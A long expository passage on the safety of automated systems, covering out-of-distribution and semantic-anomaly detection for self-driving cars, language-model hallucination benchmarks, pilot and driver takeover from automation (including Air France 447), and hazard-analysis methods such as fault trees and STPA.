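Range limits do not work for camera images, because every pixel in a picture of an overturned lorry has a valid colour. Researchers have therefore developed detectors for out-of-distribution inputs, which are inputs unlike the training data. Most compute a single score for each input and raise an alarm when it crosses a threshold.

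The simplest score uses the model's confidence. Suppose a classifier sorts objects into pedestrians, cars and trucks. It gives each class k a number z(k), and a formula called softmax turns these numbers into shares that add up to 1:

share of class k = e^(z(k)) / (sum of e^(z(j)) over all classes j).

For a clear picture of a pedestrian, the numbers might be 5, 2 and 1, which gives a top share of 94%. For a blurred shape, they might be 2, 1.5 and 1, which gives 51%. With a threshold of 70%, the blurred shape raises an alarm. But the shares of the three known classes always add up to 1, which leaves no share for an object outside those classes. A deer that shares a few features with pedestrians might also produce 5, 2 and 1, and its top share of 94% would raise no alarm.

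Another score measures distance from the training data. Just before its final answer, a neural network summarises the image as a list of numbers called features. Engineers record the average features of each class, μ, and a matrix Σ that describes how the features vary. For a new image with features x, they calculate

(x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

for each class and keep the smallest result, which is the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class. With only one feature, it is the square of the number of standard deviations from the average, so an object four standard deviations away scores 16.

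Detectors can also try to rebuild the input. An autoencoder is a network that compresses an image into a short code and then expands the code into a copy of the image. Engineers train it on familiar images until the copies are good. It should copy very different images poorly, so the reconstruction error (the difference between an image and its copy) serves as a score for unfamiliarity. Diffusion models allow a similar test, in which software adds noise to an image and measures how well the model removes it. These scores fail if the model has learned to reproduce edges and textures in general, because it can then copy an unfamiliar object as well as a familiar one.

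Engineers usually have only familiar data for setting the threshold. They score familiar images that they kept out of training and put the threshold where, say, 5% of them would raise an alarm. The false alarm rate, the share of familiar inputs that raise an alarm, then stays at about 5% as long as new familiar inputs resemble those images. The true alarm rate, the share of unfamiliar inputs that raise an alarm, depends on inputs that nobody has collected. A more sensitive threshold increases both rates. Researchers often summarise performance across all thresholds by the AUROC, the chance that a random unfamiliar input gets a more unusual score than a random familiar one. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5.

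### Why most alarms are false

Suppose that 1 scene in 10,000 is unfamiliar, and that a detector has a true alarm rate of 95% and a false alarm rate of 5%. A million scenes then produce these alarms:

| | Scenes | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar | 100 | 95 |
| Familiar | 999,900 | 49,995 |

Only 95 of the 50,090 alarms are correct, or about 1 in 500. If the detector checked one scene per second, it would raise about 180 false alarms per hour of driving, which would be acceptable in a car only if each alarm had a very mild effect.

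For half of the alarms to be right, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 1 in 10,500. Engineers can check whether a detector achieves this, because familiar scenes are plentiful. Checking the 95% detection rate is much harder, because it requires a representative sample of unfamiliar scenes.

By the same calculation, detectors often look better in tests than they would in service, because researchers commonly build test sets in which about half the images are unfamiliar. On such a set, 95% of the alarms from the detector in the example would be correct.

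### What the scores measure

A detector with these rates would outperform many that researchers have tested. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, examined 14 image models trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They set the threshold to pass 95% of familiar images and found that detectors based on confidence scores let through more than 60% of unfamiliar ones on average. At those rates, if 1 scene in 10,000 were unfamiliar, at most about 1 alarm in 1,250 would be correct.

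Li and colleagues argue that confidence scores measure how clearly one known label fits better than the others, not how unfamiliar an input is. A familiar ImageNet photograph can get a low score because it contains several objects and more than one label is correct. When they tested how well the scores separated such photographs from unfamiliar ones, the AUROC was only about 0.6.

Distance scores depend on which features the model has learned. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The distance score had an AUROC of 0.537, little better than chance. Training had not required the network to tell cats from dogs, so its features for the two animals overlapped. Even when the right features exist, an engineer does not know which ones will help detect an unfamiliar image. Keeping only the most useful features raised the AUROC by more than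 10 percentage points on average, but choosing them required examples of the unfamiliar images. Choosing features to detect one kind of unfamiliar image also made the score worse at detecting other kinds.

Generative models learn how probable each input is, which seems closer to what is needed, but a more accurate model of familiar data can be worse at detecting unfamiliar data. Li and colleagues show this with an example using single numbers. Familiar numbers follow a bell curve centred on 0 and unfamiliar ones a bell curve centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. An exact model of the familiar numbers rates −2 and 2 as equally improbable, although −2 is almost certainly familiar, and achieves an AUROC of 0.86. A badly wrong model, which places the familiar numbers far below zero, rates larger numbers as more unusual and achieves 0.92. In tests on ImageNet features, detection improved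 steadily as the researchers made their model of the familiar data worse.

The paper also tests several proposed remedies:

- Engineers can add an "anything else" class and train it on examples. A network that learned keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as "anything else", then correctly rejected bottles and cans but not hamsters and mice.
- They can train a model to be unsure about a collection of odd images. This improved detection on most of the tests, but it cut accuracy by more than 10% on familiar objects whose appearance had changed.
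- They can train several models and treat disagreement as a warning. The disagreement shrinks as the models see more familiar data, so detection can get worse with more training.
- They can use a larger model trained on far more images. This helped, but the largest model still left an error of more than 5% on the hardest test, even for a classifier trained on both familiar and unfamiliar examples.

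Li and colleagues call the use of classifiers to recognise novelty fundamentally flawed. That criticism is fair, but engineers may care more about detecting mistakes. A low confidence score for a familiar but confusing object is a reason for a car to slow down, even though it is a false alarm in novelty detection. The changing classifications of the woman pushing a bicycle at Tempe were a warning of this kind, whether or not she counts as out of distribution.

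### What familiar examples can guarantee

A better score might overcome some of these failures. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) asked whether any method could succeed in general. They considered a set of possible worlds, each with its own familiar and unfamiliar inputs. Detection is learnable if a single training method, using only familiar examples, gets arbitrarily close to the lowest achievable error in every world as the number of examples grows.

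No method can reliably learn to detect unfamiliar situations if there are no limits on what familiar and unfamiliar situations can be like, because the two may overlap. Suppose a detector can sense only fog, which appears in 1% of familiar scenes and half of unfamiliar ones. If 1 scene in 1,000 is unfamiliar, then 100,000 scenes include 999 foggy familiar ones and 50 foggy unfamiliar ones, so the detector makes fewer errors by treating foggy scenes as familiar. If half of all scenes are unfamiliar, there are 500 foggy familiar scenes and 25,000 foggy unfamiliar ones, so it makes fewer errors by raising an alarm. The training data contain no unfamiliar scenes, so the detector cannot learn from them which case applies.

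Fang and colleagues express this as a condition. Let α be the share of inputs that are unfamiliar, R_in the error on familiar inputs and R_out the error on unfamiliar ones. Learnability requires that, for every α,

min[(1 − α)R_in + αR_out] = (1 − α) min R_in + α min R_out.

A single detector must do as well as possible on both familiar inputs that look unusual and unfamiliar inputs. Accepting everything gives the lowest error on the first kind, and rejecting everything gives the lowest error on the second. When the two kinds overlap, no detector can achieve the lowest error on both.

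Removing the overlap does not always make detection learnable. For a standard type of neural network, Fang and colleagues prove that detection is learnable across all worlds without overlap if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. A digital camera can produce only a finite number of different images, but far too many for this to help in practice. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) proves similar limits for detectors judged by how well they rank inputs (the AUROC) instead of by their errors.

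Detection becomes learnable under some further conditions, for example when unfamiliar images differ clearly from familiar ones in both content and style. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, examined such conditions under a more lenient standard, which lets the number of examples needed vary from world to world. They disproved a conjecture of Fang and colleagues by showing that, even under this standard, a lack of overlap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs is not enough to make detection learnable. But they proved that detection is learnable if unfamiliar inputs always lie more than some known distance from familiar ones.

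Their detector for that case accepts a new input only if it lies within the known distance of some training example. It never accepts an unfamiliar input, because all of those are farther away, and with enough examples it accepts nearly all familiar ones. But it can need an enormous number of examples. If familiar inputs span ten times that distance along each feature, there are 100 grid cells to fill with examples for two features and a million for six.

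Neither paper shows that detectors must fail in practice. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that existing methods may work reasonably well because real data and popular tests have helpful properties. However, a designer who assumes a minimum distance between familiar and unfamiliar inputs is making an environment assumption about things nobody has yet seen, which training examples can't confirm.

### Unusual scenes and dangerous ones

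Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would give a car many alarms about harmless things, such as a new style of street lamp. Li and colleagues point out that designers often want a system to cope with changes like noisier images or scans from another hospital, rather than report them.

A detector can score well on a test by picking up differences that don't matter. Runwal, Gajare and colleagues (2026), in *A Semantic Observer Layer for Autonomous Vehicles*, trained a conventional detector to separate clean roads from damaged ones, and it did so almost perfectly, with an AUROC close to 1. But the photographs of clean roads came from one collection and those of damaged roads from another, taken with different cameras in different places. The researchers concluded that the detector had mostly learned to tell the two collections apart.

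A dangerous scene can also consist entirely of familiar parts. *Can VLMs Unlock Semantic Anomaly Detection?* (Brusnicki, Pop and colleagues, 2025) defines a semantic anomaly as a scene in which familiar objects are related in an unexpected way. Traffic lights and trucks are common, but a truck carrying traffic lights can confuse a self-driving car that stops for red lights. A detector that examined the two objects separately would score both as ordinary. Most of Waymo's recalls, including the one for school buses, also concerned objects that its cars could recognise.

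Scenes that look equally odd can also require different responses. *Action-Conditioned VLM Monitoring for Autonomous Vehicle Semantic Anomalies* (Adejumo, Ankalkope and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a car that should not brake for a stop sign printed on a billboard but should brake for a charged fire hose lying across the lane. The paper therefore defines an anomaly by both the scene and the car's action, so driving past the billboard is normal but driving over the hose is an anomaly.

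*Detecting and Mitigating System-Level Anomalies of Vision-Based Controllers* (2023) applies a similar definition to a simulated Cessna that uses a camera to stay on the runway. An image counts as anomalous only if the controller's response to it, and to the images that follow, eventually takes the aircraft off the runway, so an ordinary-looking image can be anomalous and a strange one normal. The drawback is that somebody has to work out which images lead to failure for each controller, and the answer may change when engineers update the controller.

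### Vision-language models as judges

A detector of semantic anomalies needs some general knowledge, for example that people print stop signs on billboards. Vision-language models, which take images and text as input and answer in text, have learned much of this knowledge from large collections of both. An engineer can give such a model an image of a scene and ask whether anything is wrong.

Brusnicki and colleagues tested how well 32 models detect anomalies in real driving images. The models caught between 16% and 82% of the anomalies. GPT-5 caught 77%, and 88% of its alarms were correct, but it took 28.7 seconds per image on average. At 25 metres per second, a car on a fast road covers about 700 metres in that time. The fastest model, an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash, took 2.6 seconds and caught 62%.

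More structured questions improved detection. The Gemini model caught 90% of anomalies when the researchers had it describe the street, the infrastructure, the moving objects and the weather before judging the scene. This took five queries and, in the best version, 17.8 seconds. The researchers then used the same procedure to label thousands of images and trained a small open model on them. That model caught 91% of anomalies, up from 48% before training, and took 0.08 seconds.

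This removes the delay, but the small model was trained on examples of anomalies and tested on images from the same collection. It might do no better on a new kind of anomaly than the model in Li and colleagues' experiment did on hamsters. A Gemini model drafted the labels for the test images, and two people corrected them. Half of the test images were anomalous. If only 1 scene in 10,000 were anomalous, the model's false alarm rate of about 3% would mean that about 1 alarm in 330 was right.

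Runwal and colleagues aimed for a monitor that could run on a car and judge the scene once or twice per second. They cut the time for each judgement from about 25 seconds to half a second by using a faster calculation method and a more compact model. On video clips made for the hazard perception part of the British driving test, the model detected 51 of 66 hazards (77%). It also raised false alarms in 84 of 180 normal stretches (47%), which is roughly one every two seconds if it makes one judgement per second.

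One proposal is to act only after several alarms in a row. If errors were independent, requiring four would reduce the false alarm rate from 47% to 5%, but also the share of hazards caught from 77% to 36%. Successive judgements use overlapping stretches of video, so their errors are not independent, and both rates would probably fall less.

Runwal and colleagues also tried storing the model's numbers in a 4-bit format to save memory. On still photographs of roads, this version did slightly better than an 8-bit one, catching 47% of the damage against 45%. On video, it caught only 7 of 66 hazards (11%). An engineer who had tested it only on photographs would have had no reason to reject it. The paper says the monitor meets its goal of at least 80% correct alarms, but that result comes from the photographs, 79% of which showed damage. On video, only about 38% of alarms were correct, even for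 the best versions.

The same research group took a different approach in the November 2026 paper by Adejumo and colleagues. Their monitor uses a vision-language model, which processes the beginning of a short clip and selects what the car should do: continue, slow, stop or wait. The monitor then compares this selection with what the car did. On 235 computer-generated clips, it detected 77% of the wrong actions, with false alarms in 12% of the normal clips. A model that simply assessed the whole video detected 54%, with 7% false alarms.

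In a variant for which the researchers recorded more detail, the monitor caught 65 of 70 needless reactions, such as braking for a picture of a stop sign, but only 19 of 40 failures to react to a real hazard. Failures to react are often more dangerous. The median delay was 47 seconds on a data-centre processor, and the monitor can assess an action only after the car has taken it. In this form, it is useful for reviewing recorded drives but can't prevent an accident.

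The best figures come from a test on maritime images. *Foundation models on the bridge* (2025) describes a detector for an autonomous ship that compares each scene with earlier ones and raises an alarm if even the closest match is too weak. It caught every hazard, with false alarms in about 4% of normal scenes, and produced a result every one to two seconds through a cloud connection. But the test was small, and the researchers had edited the hazards into the images, which may have made them easier to detect.

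| Test | Material | Caught | False alarms | Time per judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Foundation models on the bridge* | Ship images with hazards added | 100% | About 4% | 1–2 seconds |
| Brusnicki and colleagues, small trained model | Real driving images | 91% | About 3% | 0.08 seconds |
| Runwal and colleagues, best video version | Driving-test clips | 77% | 47% | 0.5 seconds |
| Adejumo and colleagues | Generated driving clips | 77% | 12% | 47 seconds (variant) |

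The rows report different measures on different test material, so they do not rank the methods. None of the tests took place on a moving vehicle in ordinary traffic, and all contained far more anomalies than a normal drive. Models newer than those in the 2025 tests may well judge scenes better. However, the false alarm rate would have to fall several hundredfold from the 3% or 4% in the best tests for half the alarms to be correct at a base rate of 1 in 10,000.

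### How often language models guess

Language models have a similar problem when asked a question they cannot answer. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures how they respond using AA-Omniscience, a set of difficult factual questions from economically important fields, which a model can answer or decline to answer. The firm's "hallucination rate" is the share of questions the model answered wrongly, out of all those it did not answer correctly.

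The rates differ greatly between leading models. In October 2026 the firm reported 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. In November it reported 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. If declining counts as an alarm, Argon raised one on 96% of the questions it could not answer correctly, and Astra on 41%.

These figures leave out false alarms, questions that a model declined but could have answered. On an earlier 2026 ranking by Artificial Analysis, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest hallucination rate, at 1%. A model can achieve such a rate by declining nearly every question.

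How much a model knows also affects how often a user gets a wrong answer. Suppose a model answers 66 of 100 questions correctly, about as many as Claude Opus 5.5, then guesses wrongly on half of the rest and declines the other half. Of its 83 answers, 17 are wrong, or about one in five. The test's main score rewards correct answers and penalises wrong ones. When it launched the test, Artificial Analysis (2025) found that even the best models scored only slightly above zero, so they were right barely more often than wrong. By autumn 2026 Gemini 4 Carbon had reached 54.

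This evidence has limited bearing on cars and aircraft. The test uses written questions about facts, and a model that declines when it does not know a date may still misjudge a flooded road. Even the best models lack the knowledge to answer roughly one in three of the test's questions, whereas unfamiliar scenes are rare on the road. The results matter most for designs that use a language model to judge scenes, because a very capable model may still answer when it should decline. How often this happens depends heavily on the model, so engineers would need to measure it again whenever they changed models.

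Declining to act is also safer in conversation than on the road, because a user who gets no answer can look elsewhere, while a car travelling at 60 miles an hour still has to be steered.

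## How well people cope when automation hands over

An airliner cannot stop in flight, so if its autopilot disconnects, somebody has to fly it. Aviation has traditionally relied on pilots to handle situations that nobody foresaw. Makers of partly automated cars also rely on the driver, and driverless taxi companies rely partly on remote staff. Each of these designs adds the environment assumption that a person will notice the problem, understand it and respond in time.

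### Bainbridge's argument

Designers often see the operator as unreliable and try to remove the operator from the system. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge questioned this approach in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which is mainly about process industries such as power and chemicals, with some examples from the flight deck. She pointed out that designers make mistakes too, and operators have to deal with the results. Operators are also left with whatever tasks the designers could not work out how to automate. These tasks are an arbitrary collection, and operators may get little support in doing them.

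The skill needed to take over from automation fades without use. An experienced operator brings a process smoothly to a new level with a few adjustments, while an inexperienced one overshoots and makes it oscillate. Bainbridge argued that years of watching an automatic system can turn an experienced operator into an inexperienced one. Operators who are out of practice also find faults harder to diagnose, because a strange reading may come from the fault or from their own last correction. Automation usually hands over when something is already wrong and the operator needs more skill than usual.

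The operator also needs to know what the process has been doing. Bainbridge noted that people who ran plants by hand would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who takes over in an emergency has to act before they can do this.

People find it hard to watch for rare failures. Even highly motivated people can keep their attention for only about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. Designers therefore add alarms, but then somebody has to notice when an alarm fails. An automatic controller can also hide a developing fault by correcting for its effects until the controller reaches the limit of what it can correct.

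Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown where shutting down is simple and cheap. For systems that have to keep running, such as an aircraft in flight, she recommended regular practice on the real controls or in a simulator. Nobody can simulate an unknown fault, so training for extreme situations has to teach general strategies rather than specific responses. Bainbridge found it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them to provide intelligence. Operators of the most reliable systems may need the most training because they get the least practice on the job.

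### Which skills fade

Bainbridge's paper is five pages of argument and contains little data on pilots. In a later partial test, sixteen active Boeing 747 pilots flew a simulator with various parts of the automation switched off. Only two said they ever practised with both the autopilot and the flight director off. Even so, the sixteen scanned the instruments and handled the controls fairly well, and on approach none strayed more than 300 feet from an assigned altitude.

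The pilots had more trouble with the mental tasks that automation normally handles, such as tracking the aircraft's position without a map display, working out the next navigational step and recognising a failed instrument. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying tended to do worse on these tasks. When asked at intervals what they were thinking about, pilots reported thoughts unrelated to the flight 20% of the time with the autopilot on, and 7% of the time when flying by hand without the flight director.

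Bainbridge's prediction therefore holds better for knowledge and attention than for physical control. But these pilots had nearly 18,000 flying hours on average and had all learned to fly by hand. Bainbridge warned that early automated plants were "riding on" the skills of former manual operators, and this result may likewise depend on skills the pilots gained by flying manually.

Handling skills do sometimes fail in service. The ATSB's *In-flight upset involving Boeing 747-438, VH-OJU* describes a crew who stalled their aircraft near Hong Kong in 2017 and did not complete the recovery actions. The stall warning went off again, and the pilots' corrections made the aircraft oscillate, causing minor injuries. The ATSB found that the airline's limited guidance on such recoveries had made it harder for crews to keep the necessary skills.

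### Malfunctions on ordinary flights

Investigators study the flights on which pilots failed. To learn about other flights, airlines use line operations safety audits, in which trained observers sit in the cockpit and record threats and errors. *Report of the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation WG* (2013) combined these audits with accident and incident reports and interviews. The working group included US regulators, manufacturers, airlines, pilots and researchers.

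Observers recorded an aircraft malfunction as a threat on 20% of normal flights and bad weather on almost 60%. Only one flight in ten went entirely as the crew had originally planned and entered it. Most malfunctions have a checklist, but the working group also found failures that designers had not anticipated, which crews had to handle using their own knowledge and skill. In 2005 a Malaysia Airlines Boeing 777 pitched up near Perth because its software used data from an accelerometer already known to be faulty. The crew recovered, although the aircraft's documents gave them no specific guidance. In 2008 both engines of a British Airways 777 lost power on final approach to Heathrow. The crew kept the wings level until the aircraft hit the ground short of the runway, and everyone on board survived.

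A NASA team has tried to quantify this contribution. *The Important Data You Dont See* (2024), published by the pilots' union ALPA, reports the team's result as more than 157,000 interventions for every accident to which human error contributed. The calculation starts from 629,000 successful jet flights per accident between 2007 and 2016. If 20% of those flights had a malfunction, there were about 126,000 malfunctions per accident. Human error is usually estimated to play a part in 80% of accidents, and dividing by 0.8 gives 157,000.

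But the figure counts malfunctions, most of which would not have ended in a crash even if no pilot had intervened. The working group defined a threat as anything that can complicate a flight and reduce safety margins. Holbrook, Stewart and colleagues (2019), in *Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation*, restate the 20% more strongly, as malfunctions "requiring flight crew intervention". Still, if just one malfunction in 157,000 would have caused an accident without a pilot, pilots would prevent as many accidents as their errors contribute to. The true share is probably higher, at least on today's aircraft, whose designers counted on a pilot being there. An aircraft designed to fly without pilots would handle some of those malfunctions itself.

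Holbrook and colleagues argue that airlines collect too little data on such successes. Pilots and controllers told the NASA team that they seldom report adapting to a routine disturbance, because they see it as part of the job. The team found signs of adaptation in flight recordings, such as crews who slowed their descent early and so avoided being too fast at 1,000 feet. They also cite an analysis of more than ten million arrivals at US airports, in which only 12.4% fully followed the published height and route. Some of the others may have been avoiding storms, but the recordings alone cannot show whether they were. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) argues more broadly that procedures and automation are often introduced to control human variability but would seldom work without it.

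The same records show pilots' weaknesses. The Flight Safety Foundation reports manual handling errors on about 25% of observed flights, while investigators identified such errors as a factor in slightly more than 60% of accidents. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because observers record errors as they happen, while investigators look for errors that explain an accident.

Crews also find it hard to switch to a safer plan. When an approach was unstable, for example too fast or too high, only 3% of crews broke it off and climbed away, and 98% of those climbs exceeded a limit, such as the maximum speed for the flaps. The other 97% of crews landed safely, though some landed too far down the runway or outside another limit. Each time crews land safely from an unstable approach, they have another reason to continue next time and miss a chance to practise climbing away.

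### Expected and unexpected versions of the same emergency

Airline pilots rehearse emergencies in simulators, but often know what is coming. Casner, Geven and Williams gave 18 active 747 pilots emergencies that matched their training, and all 18 responded correctly. When the researchers presented the same emergencies in unfamiliar ways, the pilots frequently struggled or made critical errors, according to *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015), a press release on the experiment. Geven attributed this to drills that let pilots practise the response but not recognising when they need it.

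The experiment did not check whether the changes had surprised the pilots, as Landman, Groen and colleagues (2017) point out in *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots*. They describe a more controlled test, in which twenty airline pilots practised recovering from stalls and other upsets, then faced the same new stall twice. A sudden tailwind cut their airspeed by 75 knots in five seconds while the aircraft trimmed itself nose-up. The researchers warned the pilots about one of the stalls, but for the other they said that the session had moved on to illusions of balance. Just as that stall began, they asked the pilots to rate their motion sickness on a scale beside the throttles.

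Pilots had significantly more trouble following the recovery procedure when the stall was a surprise, although they had practised it shortly before. Distraction may explain some of the difference, because the sickness scale also drew their eyes away from the instruments. But surprise and distraction often occur together in a real cockpit. EASA warns that a startled pilot may abandon a well-learned procedure and do the first thing that comes to mind.

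Varied practice can help. In another simulator experiment, 20 airline pilots practised flying with uneven engine thrust. Ten knew which failure was coming and repeated it in blocks, while the other ten had mixed failures without knowing which would come next. All then faced a new combination, in which one engine gradually lost power and the rudder lost most of its effect. Nine of the ten pilots with varied practice landed on the runway. Two of the other ten did, and four in that group lost control in the air.

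The gain was limited to problems related to the practice. When the airspeed indicator began to drift instead, the two groups did about equally well. Varied practice had taught the pilots how thrust and speed affect control, but there was no sign that it made them better at handling surprises in general. The groups were small, and the test came immediately after the practice.

Professional experience of unusual situations may help too. Zheng, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Test pilot and airline pilot differences in facing unexpected events*, compared how test pilots and airline pilots handled wind shear and unreliable airspeed readings. Werfelman (2023), in *Managing the Unexpected*, reports that the airline pilots took nearly twice as long to react to the false airspeed. But the samples were small, and test pilots are a highly selected group.

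Pilots may also react more slowly in flight than in simulators. Aviation Week's *Handling Surprises In The Real World, Part 1* cites the engineer David Woods, who estimates that a 5-to-10-second response in a simulator could take twice as long in flight. In eight real rejected take-offs, pilots took between 4.1 and 9.2 seconds to react. Designers who base a time limit on simulator tests therefore need a generous margin.

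### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009 an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris was cruising at 35,000 feet over the Atlantic when ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The computers detected that the readings were unreliable, and the autopilot disconnected as specified. The flight controls also switched to a simpler set of rules without the usual protection against stalling. The aircraft was flying normally, and the crew could have kept it level at about the same thrust until the probes cleared about a minute later.

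The captain was on a rest break, and two co-pilots were at the controls. One took over and pulled the nose up, and the aircraft lost speed as it climbed to nearly 38,000 feet. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds. The captain returned about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected. By then the aircraft was falling with its nose up, and he had to work out what had happened from instrument readings that made little sense together. Nobody on the flight deck identified the stall. The aircraft hit the ocean less than four and a half minutes after the disconnection, killing all 228 people on board.

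According to French investigators, the design relied on the crew to recognise the kind of failure, recall the first actions from memory to stabilise the aircraft, and then find the right checklist. But the co-pilots had never trained at high altitude for unreliable airspeed or for flying the aircraft by hand. Other crews had kept control after similar failures, so the assumption that a crew would cope usually held, but the design had no further protection when it did not.

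The stall warning also had a specification error. Its designers treated angle-of-attack readings as invalid when the measured airspeed was below 60 knots, which is sensible for an aircraft on the ground. Flight 447 stalled so deeply that its measured speed fell below that limit, and the warning stopped. When the crew briefly lowered the nose, the only action that could have saved them, the readings became valid and the warning started again, which discouraged them from continuing.

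Airlines and regulators have since worked hard to train pilots for unreliable airspeed, but *Information Management to Mitigate Loss of Control Airline Accidents*, which describes NASA research, reports that it can still confuse skilled, trained pilots. A partial remedy is a first response that works before anyone has diagnosed the fault. The Flight Safety Foundation describes a simulator study in which some crews learned to put the nose on the horizon, set 80% power and level the wings before analysing what was wrong. This routine, like a runtime monitor that checks for a general symptom, does not depend on anyone having predicted the cause.

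Hancock, Cruit and colleagues argue in *Relevant Research Assessment Concerning Pilot Response to Unexpected Events* (2022) that advanced aircraft have too many possible states for anyone to write a checklist for each. They also expect surprises to become rarer and less alike as automation improves. If they are right, future emergencies will resemble past ones less closely, and crews will have less experience to draw on.

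### Mode confusion

A pilot can also misunderstand automation that is working correctly. Mode confusion occurs when a pilot expects the behaviour of one mode while the system is in another. The working group found mode selection errors in 27% of the accidents it reviewed. Designers contribute to these errors when they create many similar modes and let the system switch between them without a command, as an autopilot does when it captures an altitude.

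In 2004, the crew of a Pinnacle Airlines jet climbed in vertical speed mode, which holds a chosen rate of climb. At high altitude, where the engines have less power to spare, the autopilot can hold that rate only by letting the aircraft slow down. The jet reached 41,000 feet with too little speed, and later crashed. Investigators called the choice of mode a misuse of automation. But that misuse was possible only because the mode gave rate of climb priority over airspeed, which isn't clear from its name.

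Many airlines responded by having pilots call out every mode change. Observers found that crews could announce a mode correctly and still misjudge where it would take the aircraft. The crews who avoided confusion worked out what the automation would do next and discussed it in more detail than the rules required. Some airlines told the working group that they had stressed the callouts so much that pilots paid too little attention to the flight path.

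### Drivers and remote assistants

Airline pilots train regularly and usually have some altitude in which to recover. Drivers of partly automated cars have neither advantage. In simulator studies, drivers typically take back control about three seconds after an alarm, by which time a car at 30 metres per second has gone 90 metres. Drivers with their hands back on the wheel may still not understand the traffic around them. The alarm also sounds only after the car has detected a problem, and Uber's car at Tempe gave its operator no useful warning.

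Evidence from public roads supports the same conclusion. In April 2024 NHTSA closed an investigation of Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, which requires the driver to watch the road throughout. The agency identified 211 crashes in which the front of a Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or hit less hard. Tesla had already recalled about two million cars to add stronger reminders, but after further crashes NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether that was enough. Like accident reports in aviation, these records leave out the drivers who braked in time, because there was no crash to investigate.

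Some newer systems let drivers look away until the car signals them to take over. International rules for such systems on motorways generally require the car to give the driver at least ten seconds to respond before it begins an emergency stop. This design is better because it no longer relies on the driver responding. However, the car must still detect ten seconds ahead that it will need help, which is hardest in a situation that nobody anticipated.

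Remote assistants for driverless taxis usually answer questions instead of steering. They do not have to react within a second or two, because the car can wait, but they join a scene they have not been watching. Bainbridge's plant operators needed at least a quarter of an hour to get a feel for the process, but a remote assistant may have only a few seconds of video. The Waymo car that passed a school bus in Austin in January 2026 was acting on an assistant's wrong answer. The companies do not publish error rates, so nobody outside them knows how often this happens. Remote help can also run short when many cars need it at once, as happened during the San Francisco power cut.

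### Flying with fewer pilots

Aircraft makers and some airlines want fewer pilots on the flight deck. In one proposal, two pilots would share a long flight that now needs three or four, and one would rest during the cruise while the other flew alone. In another, a single pilot would fly the whole flight.

NASA and the FAA studied both ideas in a Boeing 737 simulator, with ordinary two-pilot crews for comparison. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, they wanted to measure what pilots contribute on routine flights and after system failures, and to use the results to design better automation. The foundation's *Cutting Back?* reports that the researchers concluded pilots' adaptability was instrumental in safe recoveries, even when one pilot flew alone. That supports keeping a person on board, but it is weaker evidence for keeping two.

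Europe's aviation regulator commissioned its own study and published the conclusions in 2025. The researchers could not show that flying with one pilot at the controls during the cruise would be as safe as today's two-pilot operation, at least with current cockpits. Their concerns included a lone pilot falling ill or asleep, the loss of cross-checking between pilots, and the time a resting pilot needs to wake fully and understand the situation. The captain of Air France 447 also needed time to understand the situation when he returned from a short break, with two colleagues already at the controls.

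Failing to show that the smaller crew would be as safe does not prove that it would be more dangerous. To settle the question, regulators would need to know how often the second pilot catches an error or malfunction that the first would have missed, and how often two pilots confuse each other. Airlines could start collecting that evidence on ordinary flights, where most of these corrections now go unrecorded.

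## How well engineering methods catch what designers miss

If people cannot always rescue a failing system at short notice, engineers have to find more of its mistakes beforehand or limit the harm from those they miss. They have methods for both, but only a few have a record of outcomes, such as aircraft that did not crash. The evidence for most is expert judgement or a count of the hazards found, which is a weaker measure than accidents prevented.

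### Fault trees and unsafe control actions

Engineers at Bell Laboratories devised fault tree analysis in the early 1960s for the Minuteman missile. The analyst starts with an event to avoid and works backwards through its causes, joining them with "and" and "or". Suppose the event is that a car fails to brake for an obstacle. This happens if the computer fails, or the brakes fail, or the radar and the camera both fail. If the computer fails on one trip in 100,000, the brakes on one in a million, and the radar and the camera each on one in 1,000, all independently, the chance per trip is about

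1/100,000 + 1/1,000,000 + (1/1,000 × 1/1,000) = 12 in a million.

The computer accounts for 10 of the 12, so the engineers should improve it first. But this tree would not have helped anyone foresee the Tempe accident, in which every part worked. An analyst can add a branch for software that does not expect a pedestrian, but nothing in the procedure would lead them to add it, and nobody could reliably estimate its probability.

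Leveson uses the term "system accidents" for accidents that arise from interactions between parts rather than from the failure of one part. US regulators once warned that an aircraft's stall warning could come late if the stall began while the flaps were moving, even though each component worked as specified. A system can have far too many interactions to check one by one. Leveson's model of the logic in TCAS II, a system that warns airliners of mid-air collisions, has about 10⁴⁰ states.

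Leveson later developed a method for finding such problems, systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA). The analyst lists the losses to prevent and the hazardous states that could lead to them, then draws a diagram of who or what controls what. For every command in the diagram, the analyst asks when it would be unsafe to give it, omit it, mistime it, or end it too soon or too late. Finally, the analyst asks why a controller might act in one of these unsafe ways, for instance because its model of its surroundings is wrong.

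The table applies this to a car's automatic braking command. The hazards are hitting something ahead and being hit from behind.

| How the command is unsafe | Example | Requirement that follows |
|---|---|---|
| The car does not brake | A person crosses away from a crosswalk | Brake for anything that may enter the car's path, whatever its class |
| The car brakes without need | It stops on a motorway for a shadow | Confirm the obstacle before braking fully in fast traffic |
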